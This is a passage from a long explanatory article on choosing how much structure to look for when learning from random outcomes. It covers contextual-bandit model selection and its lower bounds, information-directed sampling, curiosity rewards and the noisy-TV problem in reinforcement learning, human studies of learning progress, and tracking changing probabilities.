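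If the context is noise, the total almost certainly stays below the threshold, and regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If using the context would earn g more per round, the total passes the threshold after about ((√d + √K)/g)² rounds. With five options, 50 features and a gain of 0.1 per round, that is about 8,700 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the context matters only slightly, OSOM may ignore it forever, but then the loss from ignoring it is small. Like Ethier's test for a roulette number, this test detects whether the context is worth using rather than whether it has any effect.

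The researchers ran OSOM on simulated problems with five options, 50 features and 300 rounds. When the context was noise, OSOM lost far less than an algorithm that always used the context. When the context mattered, OSOM did almost as well as that algorithm, while one that ignored the context kept losing at a constant rate.

OSOM can run its test without giving up reward because the contexts vary at random and the weights are the same for every option. Each round provides evidence about the weights whichever option OSOM takes, so it can test as it goes, much as a card player can look for streaks while always saying blue. The guarantee therefore requires contexts that are drawn afresh each round and vary in every direction.

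### Moving up to larger models

Foster and colleagues consider a series of linear models, each of which includes all the features of the one before. Their algorithm, ModCB, starts with the smallest model and moves up when a test shows that a larger one would predict better. They assume less about how the contexts vary, so ModCB has to gather some of its evidence by choosing options at random. With two options, it would make about 19,000 random choices in a million rounds.

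The test works because finding out whether extra features help takes far less data than learning how to use them. To learn d weights, an agent needs at least about d observations, but ModCB's test needs only about √d. For 10,000 features, that is 100 observations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The test multiplies each reward by the features that came with it and compares the results for every pair of observations. The pairs tend to agree if the extra features have an effect, and otherwise agree no more often than by chance. Since n observations make about n²/2 pairs, the noise averages out quickly, even though the data are too few to estimate any single weight well.

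ModCB's regret over T rounds is about T^(2/3) × d^(1/3), where d is the number of features in the smallest adequate model. With ten features and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for an algorithm given the right model from the start. In a simulation with 1,000 features of which only ten mattered, ModCB consistently beat an algorithm that used them all. On average, it also beat one that was told the number was ten. Foster and colleagues found that ModCB sometimes settled on fewer than ten features, which let it learn a nearly optimal policy faster.

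### Why adapting has a price

The same researchers asked in *Open Problem* (2020) whether an algorithm could adapt in this way to any series of policy sets, not just linear ones. Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that no algorithm can.

Their counterexample can be restated as a card game with a deck that is half blue and half red. On each card, the player can either guess the colour, winning a nickel if correct, or pass and collect a sure 0.55 nickels. A thousand tipsters each call a colour on every card. Either they are all guessing at random, or one of them is right 60% of the time. Guessing reveals the card, and so shows which tipsters were right, but passing leaves it face down. If all the tipsters are guessing at random, each guess earns the player 0.05 nickels less on average than passing. If one is right 60%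 of the time, following that tipster earns 0.05 nickels more on average than passing.

Identifying the good tipster takes about 10 bits of evidence, and each revealed card gives 0.029 bits on average, so the player needs around 340 guesses. Marinov and Zimmert prove that learning whether there is a good tipster at all takes a number of guesses of the same order, so the player can't give up much sooner if there isn't one. In a linear model, a test can check the combined effect of d weights without estimating each one, but here there is only one effect to find, and it is easy to mistake for the luck of the other 999 tipsters.

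A player who guesses rarely to avoid losing money when the tipsters are useless will therefore also miss a good tipster. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most C√T when passing is best. Marinov and Zimmert show that its regret can be as high as (L/C)√T when some tipster is good, where L is the natural logarithm of the number of policies. The table gives examples for L = 100 in multiples of √T, ignoring constant factors.

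| Regret when passing is best | Worst regret when a tipster is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |

An algorithm that knew which kind of world it was in could achieve 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The bottom row is what an agent gets by assuming from the start that there may be a good tipster. The penalty for not knowing can't be much lower than the table suggests, and Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves any of these trade-offs, up to logarithmic factors. The exact trade-off applies to algorithms that pick a tipster before hearing that round's calls, but a separate theorem rules out, for any algorithm, the guarantee that Foster and colleagues had hoped for.

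The extra regret arises because the only evidence about structure comes from options that look worse than passing. If the experimenter turned every card over, even after a pass, the player could score all the tipsters while passing. The same problem can arise when the options come without any context. Marinov and Zimmert cite a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore, who showed that with K options, an algorithm with a regret of only √T against one favoured option must risk a regret of about K√T against another. With a hundred options, keeping regret that low against a favourite can raise the possible regret against another option from 10√T to 100√T.

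Not knowing how much structure there is doesn't always make an algorithm perform much worse. *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021) finds that the added loss is negligible for a series of linear models if one of them is correct and the features are varied enough. An agent facing a new problem should therefore consider whether its ordinary choices will reveal enough about the alternatives. If so, it can start with a simple model and keep it until the data contradict it. Otherwise, it has to decide how much extra exploration to do.

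### When no model on the list is right

Most of these guarantees assume that one of the models is correct. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true payoffs. Suppose a linear model's predictions are off by up to ε. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), good algorithms have a regret of about d√T + ε√d × T when there are many options, and a loss proportional to εT is unavoidable. With ten features, an error of 0.01 and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000 and the second 31,600. As the game goes on, the first term becomes negligible per round, but the second stays at about 3% of a reward per round. The paper also studies a case in which the model's errors are smaller for options closer to the best, and there the loss per round can still shrink towards zero.

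Recent papers differ on how much it matters if the agent doesn't know ε. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) finds that when contexts follow a Markov chain, the extra loss from misspecification is proportional to ε even if the algorithm doesn't know ε, and knowing it would remove only a logarithmic factor. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that knowing a model is wrong, without any limit on how wrong, is equivalent to having no model.

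The two papers study different goals, which probably explains most of the disagreement. An agent that only wants to earn a lot can use a nearly correct model without knowing that it is nearly correct, but one that has to certify which options are best can't rely on a model whose errors might be large enough to reverse the ranking.

### Paying only for information about the best choice

An agent that has to pay for evidence needs a way to decide which evidence is worth buying. The Gittins index answers this exactly, but only in special cases. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that applies much more widely. On each round, the agent calculates two things for every option: how much reward it expects to lose by choosing it instead of the best option, and how much the result is expected to reduce its uncertainty about which option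 is best. It then chooses options with the probabilities that minimise

(expected loss)² / (information gained about the best option)

Because the loss is squared, an option that costs twice as much has to provide four times as much information to be equally attractive.

Suppose one deck pays a nickel on 50% of draws, while a second pays on either 70% or 30%, and the agent believes with probability b that it is 70%. Drawing from the first deck gives no information, because the agent already knows its odds. Under the formula, the agent draws from the second deck with probability b / (1 − 2b) if b is below one third, and on every round otherwise. If b is 25%, the agent tries the second deck half the time. At 10% it does so on one round in eight, and at 1% on about one in a hundred. It never gives up completely, but it explores less as the evidence against the second deck accumulates.

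In *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) analysed a version of this problem with one fair coin and one of unknown bias, and found that regret grows logarithmically with the length of the game. They also studied two coins with opposite biases, which resemble Acuña and Schrater's coupled slot machines. In that case regret stays below a fixed limit, because the agent learns as much from the coin it prefers as from the other.

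This formula values only information about which choice is best. If an agent had to pay to see cards from the deck with slight streaks, which never change the best bet, the formula would give it no reason to do so, however uncertain it was about the streaks. The formula also assigns no value to seeing noise, even when the agent can't predict it, because noise carries no information about which option is best.

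Under this formula, the agent can also choose an option that never pays. Suppose one of 64 decks pays a nickel on every draw, the others pay nothing, and a button that pays nothing shows which deck is the good one. Pressing the button costs one nickel in lost reward and provides 6 bits of information, for a ratio of 1/6. Drawing from a random deck costs almost as much and provides only 0.12 bits, for a ratio of about 8, so the agent presses the button.

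Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, would never press the button. It samples one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The button is not the best choice under any hypothesis, so the agent tries the decks one by one and loses 31.5 nickels on average before it finds the good one. Thompson sampling is a kind of probability matching, but it matches the probability that an option is best, not how often the option pays. Once the agent is sure that 70% of the cards are blue and the draws are independent, it always predicts blue.

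### What worst-case guarantees leave out

An algorithm with a worst-case guarantee has to protect against every environment on its list, including those the agent considers very unlikely. In the tipster game, the player needs about 340 guesses, at 0.05 nickels each, to identify a good tipster. If 10,000 cards remain, the search pays only if the probability that there is a good tipster is above about 3.6%, even if the search always succeeds. A player who knows that the tipsters are strangers picked off the street can reasonably pass on every card, while one who has heard that a tipster can see the experimenter's hand should start guessing at once. The Marinov and Zimmert bound does not depend on this knowledge.

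An agent with a prior can aim for low regret on average across the environments it considers possible. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses a prior to choose among several learners, each suited to a different kind of environment. On each round, the algorithm draws one possible environment from its posterior, calculates how much each learner's past choices would have lost in that environment, and lets the learner with the smallest total choose next. A learner that has made few choices has had little chance to lose, so every learner eventually gets a turn.

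With M learners, the regret of this algorithm is about cM√T + √(MT), where c√T is the regret of the best learner for the environment. This is an average, so the algorithm can still do badly in rare environments. The result also assumes that the prior is correct. When Afshar and colleagues gave the algorithm a wrong prior in experiments, including at least one learner with the right assumptions helped it recover.

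*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses the ratio from information-directed sampling to bound both average regret under a prior and regret against an opponent who chooses the payoffs. These bounds are related because a worst-case guarantee is roughly what a Bayesian agent could guarantee if an opponent chose its prior to make the problem as hard as possible. Few real environments are that hard, so an agent with even rough knowledge of how often it meets structure can usually do better.

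An agent can also learn this from experience. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trained transformers on many problems from one family to decide which test to run next and when to stop. The training reward subtracted a point for every test and, on stopping, added an amount proportional to the probability of the most likely hypothesis. On new problems from the same family, the networks did about as well as algorithms designed for those problems, without being told how the test results depended on the answer. Their stopping rule reflects how common each kind of structure was in training, so it can be wrong for problems from a different family.

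## Improvement in prediction as a signal to continue or stop

The methods described so far choose from a list of options, such as Markov chains of different orders or a thousand tipsters. A robot that learns to predict its camera's next image with a neural network has no such list, because the network can represent too many patterns for anyone to list them and give each one a prior. But the robot can still measure how wrong its predictions are and whether they are improving, and use this to decide whether to keep watching something or move on.

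Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In many environments, rewards are so rare that a program acting at random almost never finds one. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, calculated from the program's own predictions, to draw the program towards things it could learn about. They call the network that makes these predictions a world model.

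### The noisy-TV problem

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an intrinsic reward equal to the prediction error. An agent with this reward goes where its predictions are worst, learns to predict what it finds there, and moves on as the error falls. If it finds something it can't learn to predict, the error stays high and the agent doesn't move on.

Suppose an agent can watch any of four decks, and its reward for each card is its surprise in bits, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Once it has learned all it can, it gets no reward from the deck that repeats seven blues and three reds. Its average reward per card is 0.51 bits from the original streaky deck, 0.88 from the independent 70% deck, and 1 from a deck that is half blue and half red. The agent will therefore watch the half-and-half deck forever, although it has nothing left to learn there. *Curiosity in Hindsight*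 (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that this reward settles at the entropy of the outcomes, which is the amount of noise in them, measured in bits.

This failure is usually called the noisy-TV problem. An agent that seeks surprise will stop in front of a television showing static, because every frame is unpredictable. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent a remote control for such a television and found that even a method designed to ignore irrelevant noise was vulnerable when the agent's own actions could produce it.

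In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) place an agent in a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows a picture made of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture. In the right half, the pixels are random on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, for the whole picture. Agents rewarded for prediction error soon spent all their time in the random half. After 35,000 steps, their average error on the left half was 7.11, no better than predicting 0.5 for every pixel, while agents that moved at random had reduced theirs to 2.35.

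The trap also occurs in games that weren't designed to include it. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and returns, and the player can't predict when dynamite will explode. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that kept leaving and re-entering mazes while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it explored less and less of the maze.

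Random network distillation, a popular alternative to predicting what happens next, passes each observation through a network with fixed random settings, trains a second network to copy the output, and rewards the agent for the second network's errors. The target contains no noise, since the same image always gives the same output. But every frame of static is a new image, so the second network may never learn to copy the outputs accurately. In a test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this reward spent two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent that pursued a goal. Adding the television lowered the first agent's success rate by 11% and the second's by 8%.

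### Removing the noise from the reward

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train their network to make two predictions, one of the next image and one of its own squared error, σ². The training minimises

(squared error) / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

The first term shrinks as σ² grows, and the second stops the network from predicting a large σ² for everything. The agent's reward is the squared error minus σ², and the method also weights some of these terms. On the independent deck, with blue as 1 and red as 0, the best prediction is 0.7, which gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. As the network learns to predict σ² = 0.21, the average reward falls to zero.

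The method can also treat a pattern the network hasn't learned as noise. A network that has learned only the share of blue will predict 0.7 on the repeating deck too, with the same average squared error of 0.21. The formula is minimised when σ² equals the average squared error, whatever caused that error, so the reward falls to zero here as well, even though the deck is perfectly predictable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate the two kinds of error exactly, and that its estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

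Their agent did avoid getting stuck on the random distractions they tested. In a simple maze, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. This greatly reduced exploration by an agent that sought prediction error, but hardly affected theirs. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, their agent also did better than random network distillation when one action replaced the game screen with a random picture, but worse without that distraction. In *Bank Heist*, their agent explored more of the maze but scored fewer points, so a high score can be poor evidence of exploration.

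Jarrett and colleagues separate noise from ignorance by looking back at each outcome. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but anyone who understands the game can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which fully explains it. Their agent learns to summarize the unpredictable part of each outcome after seeing it. Its reward is high if the summary, the situation and the action together fail to reproduce the outcome, or if the summary depends on the situation or the action, because then it contains something the agent could have predicted.

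On the independent deck, the summary can be the colour of the card. It reproduces the outcome and is independent of earlier cards, so the reward is zero. On the repeating deck, the same summary fails the second condition, because the earlier cards determine the colour. The reward stays positive until the agent learns to predict the card and leaves the colour out of the summary. This avoids the variance method's mistake, as long as the agent detects the dependence. The agent uses another neural network to look for dependence, and will still treat any pattern that network can't detect as noise.

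In a maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, the same agent without hindsight repeatedly chose to do nothing, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards, the researchers made the controls slightly unreliable. The version with hindsight still found most of the rooms, but the version without it made almost no progress. These results come from three runs per setting.

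### Rewarding improvement

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions. Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's predictions improve with further observation. It should be close to zero on static, where the error is large, and it is zero on something the agent already knows, where the error is small, because in both cases the error stays the same.

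The simplest way to measure improvement is to record the error on an observation, train on that observation, and see how much the error falls, but this can greatly overstate the improvement in predicting later observations. For example, a card player who has seen 70 blues and 30 reds might estimate the chance of blue as 71/102, or 69.6%. If the next card is blue, the estimate rises to 69.9%, which would have made that card 0.006 bits less surprising. If it is red, the estimated chance of red rises from 30.4% to 31.1%, a reduction in surprise of 0.032 bits. The player therefore seems to improve whichever colour comes up, by an average of 0.014 bits. The real improvement in predicting later cards is about 200 times smaller.

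Bhaskara and Wang found that this one-step measure did worse than moving at random. They replaced it with the improvement each update makes in predicting everything the agent has seen so far. When these improvements are added up over a whole run, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving each observation's error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. The reward for an observation can therefore be its current error minus its final error. The agent doesn't know the final error in advance, so a second network learns to predict it from the errors left after each update.

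| Reward for exploring | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 |
| Present error minus predicted eventual error | 1.86 |
| Present error minus true eventual error | 1.74 |

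The second network was useful early because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. Its estimate of the error on static was within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. But random moves are a strong baseline in a small grid without walls, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method in a larger environment. The predicted error also includes anything their network can never learn, so the method would treat such patterns as noise. They regard this as an efficient use of a limited network.

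### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version learning progress monitoring. It uses two networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next image from the present image and the agent's action. When the image arrives, the agent calculates the logarithm of the mean squared error over all its pixels.
2. An error model predicts, for the same image and action, the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. It learns this from a fixed number of recent errors.

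The reward is the error model's prediction minus the current dynamics model's actual error. After a set number of steps, the agent updates both networks and the comparison moves forward by one version. Errors are measured on a log scale, so halving the error earns the same reward whether it was large or small. The agent measures each error before training on the new image, so memorising that image can't raise the reward as it does in the one-step measure.

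On pure noise, the reward averages zero but can vary a lot. If both versions of the model predict 0.7 on the independent deck, the reward is +0.51 for each blue card and −1.19 for each red one, so the agent has to see many cards before its average reward gets close to zero. The reward varies less on static, because a single frame contains thousands of random pixels whose errors largely average out.

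Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to the information gain, which is how much the data change the agent's beliefs about the right settings for its model. A reward of zero then means the agent has learned nothing. A larger reward doesn't always mean more information, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on the reward, although they describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. They assume that training finds the settings that fit the data best, which may not happen in practice.

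In their first test, a picture of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With the noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then the random digits earned more. Another method, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has already seen, kept giving more reward for the random digits.

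The researchers then tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The learning-progress agent visited the most places on average in both noisy versions: 1,434 with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and 1,340 when a random picture appeared after every idle action. Without noise, the agent that seeks unfamiliar observations came first with 1,276, compared with about 1,269 for the learning-progress agent, a figure inferred from its overall average.

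Another experiment used a simulated car on a hill and measured how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each agent explored. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that replaced its observation with random numbers.

| Reward for exploring | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91% | 61% |
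| Unfamiliar observations | 82% | 54% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |

Noise reduced exploration least with learning progress, but three of the competing methods explored more without noise. Learning progress's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were five runs and its results varied by about 15 points. Disagreement needs several world models, so it takes more computation to run.

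Learning progress came first in four of six tests on three Atari games, each played with and without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for learning progress earned points within 20 million steps, while one using random network distillation needed about 50 million. The learning-progress reward had been fading, but it rose sharply when the agent reached a new part of the game. Other methods can also pass the television test. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent with a different kind of reward visited every part of a large grid that included a noisy television.

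### How people choose what to learn

Hou and colleagues took their idea from an experiment on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose among four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a person picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. The monster's appearance determined the food in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, and the food was random in the fourth. Everyone tried each family 15 times and then had 250 free choices, for a fixed payment of one dollar.

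The researchers told about half the people to learn as much as they could for a test at the end. This group spent 37% of its free choices on the random family, more than on any other family and well above the 25% that an even split would give. The people who could do as they liked spent 23% of their choices there. Wanting to learn therefore drew people towards the random family. Even so, 88 of the 196 people preparing for a test learned all three rules, compared with 52 of the 186 others.

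To explain individual choices, Ten and colleagues scored each family by

w₁ × (share of recent guesses that were right) + w₂ × (recent improvement in that share)

The analysis used the last 15 guesses on each family to estimate the two weights for each person. A model with both terms fitted best for more than 70% of people. But the average weight on improvement was close to zero, because many people were drawn to improvement and others avoided it.

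Some people chose mostly by how much they were improving, while others preferred families where they were often wrong, much as Schmidhuber's first agent would. Of those who followed improvement, 64% learned all three rules, compared with 35% of those who sought errors. This fits the idea that following learning progress keeps people from spending too long on unlearnable tasks. The causation could also partly run the other way, since someone who is good at learning the hardest rule will improve while studying it and will seem to have stayed because of the improvement.

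Two other studies by a different group found similar behaviour. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were making more progress on it. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 four-year-olds with a game of finding hidden characters. The children preferred characters that were new or offered more progress, and those more interested in progress learned better.

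### What curiosity should be for

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask what curiosity would look like if its purpose was to make knowledge more useful. Suppose a person has met something h times and knows how to respond to it with probability c = 1 − e^(−γh), where γ is how quickly they learn it. If p is the probability of needing that knowledge later, one more encounter adds about

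p × γ × e^(−γh)

The last two factors together are learning progress, which p weights by usefulness. Dubey and Griffiths criticise using learning progress alone because it ignores usefulness and the time and effort that learning takes.

If all things are equally likely to matter, learning is most valuable for whatever the person knows least about. If the chance p that something comes up again grows with how often they have met it, h, the value peaks at h = 1/γ, when they have a 63% chance of knowing the answer. In an experiment with 40 trivia questions, people could wait ten seconds to see an answer before taking a quiz for money. When every question was equally likely to be on the quiz, they mostly looked up the answers they felt least sure of. When questions they felt confident about were more likely to be on the quiz, they mostly looked up the answers they felt moderately sure of.

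In a second experiment, people had 30 guesses to practise three games in which they had to discover a sequence of one, three or six keys. They spent most of their guesses on the three-key game. When the researchers told them that the six-key game had an 80% chance of being the one that paid, they spent most of their guesses on that game instead. People therefore don't follow learning progress alone. They may still ignore the effort that learning takes, since *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that expecting to need more effort did not change how curious people were.

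The formula also suggests when to stop. If learning follows this curve, each block of practice improves accuracy by a fixed fraction of the previous block's gain. Suppose a player's accuracy over three successive blocks of 1,000 cards is 70%, 78% and 82%. The gains were 8 points and then 4, so the player can expect further gains of 2, 1 and so on, totaling 4 points. At a nickel per correct guess, 4 points are worth 0.2 cents per card. A player who would pay more than that per card to stop concentrating should settle for 82%.

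### When predictions get worse

Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, combine learning progress, uncertainty and information gain in one account of curiosity. They measure progress as the fall in prediction error, so an activity that becomes less predictable has negative progress and the agent should avoid it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) reply in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that rising errors can also be a reason to explore, because the task may have changed or the agent may be forgetting it. They propose measuring the size of the change in error, whether it rises or falls. In one study they cite, this measure explained people's behaviour and pupil size on arithmetic tasks better than signed progress did.

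Counting both improvements and declines in prediction as progress makes the agent more vulnerable to noise. Suppose a person compares the first seven and last eight of their 15 latest guesses on the random family. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the difference in accuracy between the two parts has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The signed differences average zero over time, but their average size is about 20 points, so the random family seems to offer constant progress if the signs are ignored. Comparing two halves of a 250-guess record would lower that average size to about 5 points, but the person would take much longer to notice a real change.

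### Where learning progress gives the wrong answer

Luck can look like progress even when only gains in accuracy count. When outcomes are random, the last eight of 15 guesses will be at least 25 points more accurate than the first seven about 15% of the time. This makes slow learning hard to recognise. Someone whose accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 75% over 250 guesses will need nearly all of them before the improvement exceeds chance by two standard deviations. If they learned ten times faster, about 54 guesses would be enough. An agent that gives up after a short period without clear improvement will therefore abandon many things it could have learned.

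With some patterns, an agent's predictions do not improve until it has almost solved them. Suppose an experimenter starts with any ten cards that are not all blue, then makes each later card red if exactly one of the cards three and ten places back was red, and blue otherwise. This is a parity rule, because it depends on whether the number of reds among certain cards is odd or even. The sequence repeats every 1,023 cards, and each cycle contains every run of ten colours except ten blues exactly once. A player who predicts from the last nine cards does practically no better than chance. One who tallies which colour follows each run of ten also guesses at chance for the first 1,033 cards, then gets every card right.

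The player's learning progress is zero for more than a thousand cards, just as it would be on a deck with no pattern. Explicitly comparing hypotheses works much better if this kind of rule is on the list. There are 45 ways to choose two of the last ten cards. If the player gives these 45 rules a combined prior of one in a thousand, each rule starts about 15.5 bits behind a fair coin. The right rule gains one bit with every card it predicts, so it is more likely than not after 26 cards, including the ten it needs before it can predict. Wrong rules mispredict about half the cards and are soon eliminated.

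Whether improvement in prediction is a useful signal depends on more than how hard the pattern is to find. In a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, every letter the solver works out makes the rest of the message easier to read, so progress is a good guide. With a modern cipher, a key that is wrong in only one of its 128 bits produces text as meaningless as a random key does, so an agent following learning progress couldn't tell whether it was one bit away or had no idea. It has to use its prior and the effort each attempt takes to decide whether to continue, as a player does with a hidden seed.

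The opposite failure occurs with patterns that are easy to learn but useless. In the deck with slight streaks, which never change the best bet, a learning-progress agent would earn reward as its estimates of the chances after each colour improved. A deck with an endless supply of new, easily learned patterns of this kind would be more distracting. An explicit comparison would also detect the streaks without showing that they are useless.

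Explicit comparison can also miss patterns that none of the compared models can represent. Suppose the experimenter holds the deck slightly differently when the next card is red. A player who compares Markov chains of every order up to ten will find no pattern, because there is none in the order of the cards, and will become increasingly confident that the draws are independent. A robot that watches through a camera and trains a network on the whole image might start to predict the cards better before anybody thought to look at the experimenter's hands, and its learning progress would give it a reason to keep watching.

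## When a random environment changes

A player who correctly judges the cards to be random can be wrong a thousand cards later, because the experimenter can swap the deck. The new deck might be streaky, and a search for patterns would then succeed. The experimenter might also shuffle a deck that had been repeating a cycle of seven blues and three reds. A player who keeps following the old cycle would then get only 58% of the cards right, the same as a probability matcher. The odds of each color can also change while the draws stay independent.

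A long record makes the player slow to notice a change. Suppose the first 1,000 cards include 700 blues and 300 reds, and the share of blue then drops to 30%. If the player counts every card equally, blue's lead of 400 shrinks by an average of 0.4 per card, so blue stays ahead for about another 1,000 cards. During that time the player gets 30% of predictions right instead of 70%, which means 400 fewer correct predictions and a loss of $20.

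### Noise and change pull in opposite directions

Outcomes can be hard to predict because they scatter around a fixed value, or because the value itself moves. A learner should respond to scatter by giving less weight to each new outcome and to movement by giving more. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity. The learner keeps an estimate m and a variance w, which measures how unsure the estimate is. If v is the variance of the change from one outcome to the next and s is the variance of the noise, each outcome o leads to these updates:

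learning rate α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new m = m + α × (o − m)

new w = (1 − α) × (w + v)

The learning rate is the fraction of each surprise that goes into the new estimate. If nothing ever changes (v = 0), it shrinks towards zero and the learner ends up counting all outcomes about equally. Otherwise it settles at a level that depends on the ratio of change to noise. For the four combinations that Piray and Daw simulated, the formulas settle at these rates:

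| | Less noise (s = 1) | More noise (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower change (v = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Faster change (v = 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A learner that doesn't know v and s has to estimate them from the outcomes. Both make the outcomes vary more, but only the effect of v grows with the time between outcomes. The difference between two outcomes k steps apart has a variance of kv + 2s. With v = 0.5 and s = 3, that variance is 6.5 for neighbouring outcomes and 11 for outcomes ten steps apart. With v = 4.5 and s = 1, it is also 6.5 for neighbouring outcomes, but 47 for outcomes ten steps apart. Piray and Daw's model uses this distinction, in the form of correlations between successive outcomes, to estimate v and s at the same time.

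A learner that underestimates noise will overestimate change, and vice versa, because it attributes surprises to one or the other. If it can't detect noise, it treats every unlucky run as a change and keeps revising an accurate estimate. Piray and Daw suggest that this happens in anxiety, and that damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats, makes people mistake change for noise instead. Their support comes from simulating earlier findings, so both ideas still need direct tests. Many earlier experiments varied only how often the odds changed and used all-or-nothing rewards, like the nickels in the card task. The odds fix the noise in such rewards, so the experiments couldn't show whether people were misjudging change or noise. In other studies, people predicted numbers with varying amounts of added noise, and they lowered their learning rates as the noise increased.

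### What it costs to expect change

People behave as if they expect change even when nothing is changing. In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen reanalysed an experiment in which six people pressed a button to show whether a letter on a screen was a small or a large O. The order was random, but people responded faster when a letter continued a run of repetitions or alternations, and slower when it broke one.

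Yu and Cohen compared two Bayesian learners. One assumes that the chance of a repetition is unknown but fixed. Its response to runs fades as it gathers data, whereas people's was as strong in the second half of the session as in the first. The other learner assumes that the chance stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α (here a belief about stability, not a learning rate) and otherwise takes a new random value. Its response to runs never fades. A simple formula approximates its estimate P of the chance of a repetition:

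new P = ½(1 − α) + ⅓αx + ⅔αP

where x is 1 after a repetition and 0 after an alternation. The value that matched people's behaviour was α = 0.77, which implies a change about once every four trials. Starting from 50%, three repetitions in a row raise P to 73%, and a single alternation then brings it back to 49%.

On a deck that is half blue and half red, this belief doesn't lower a player's score. In the letter task, the faster and slower responses roughly cancel out, but Yu and Cohen calculate that the bias still causes some extra errors. On the 70% deck, a player who applied the formula to colours would usually name the last colour and get about 60% right, compared with 70% for the maximizer.

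A player who expects slower change loses much less by doing so. Suppose the player keeps a running estimate of the share of blue cards, giving each new card a fixed weight, and bets on whichever colour seems more common.

| Weight of the newest card | Predictions lost per 1,000 cards if the deck stays 70% blue | Cards before the bet switches if the deck becomes 30% blue |
|---|---|---|
| All cards equal, 1,000 seen | 0 | 1,000 |
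| 2% | Fewer than 1 | 34 |
| 5% | 2 | 14 |
| 10% | 15 | 7 |
| 20% | 40 | 3 |

A weight of 5% costs the player about ten cents per thousand cards and cuts the cost of a reversal from $20 to about 30 cents. That is worth it unless the player is certain that the deck will never change.

*Learning Patterns in Noise* (Schüür, Tam and Maloney, 2013) tested whether beliefs about change cause these effects. At first, 25 people responded to a character that appeared on the left or right at random, and they were faster when it alternated sides than when it repeated. They then trained on a version in which the chance of a repetition changed on 18% of trials, and they were notified of each change. The new values usually favoured repetitions for one group and alternations for the other. When everyone returned to the random version, the group trained on repetitions had lost the bias towards alternations,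 and the other group had kept it. The groups were small, and one of the two comparisons between them was only marginally significant, but a simple habit of weighting recent events wouldn't explain why training affected the later task.

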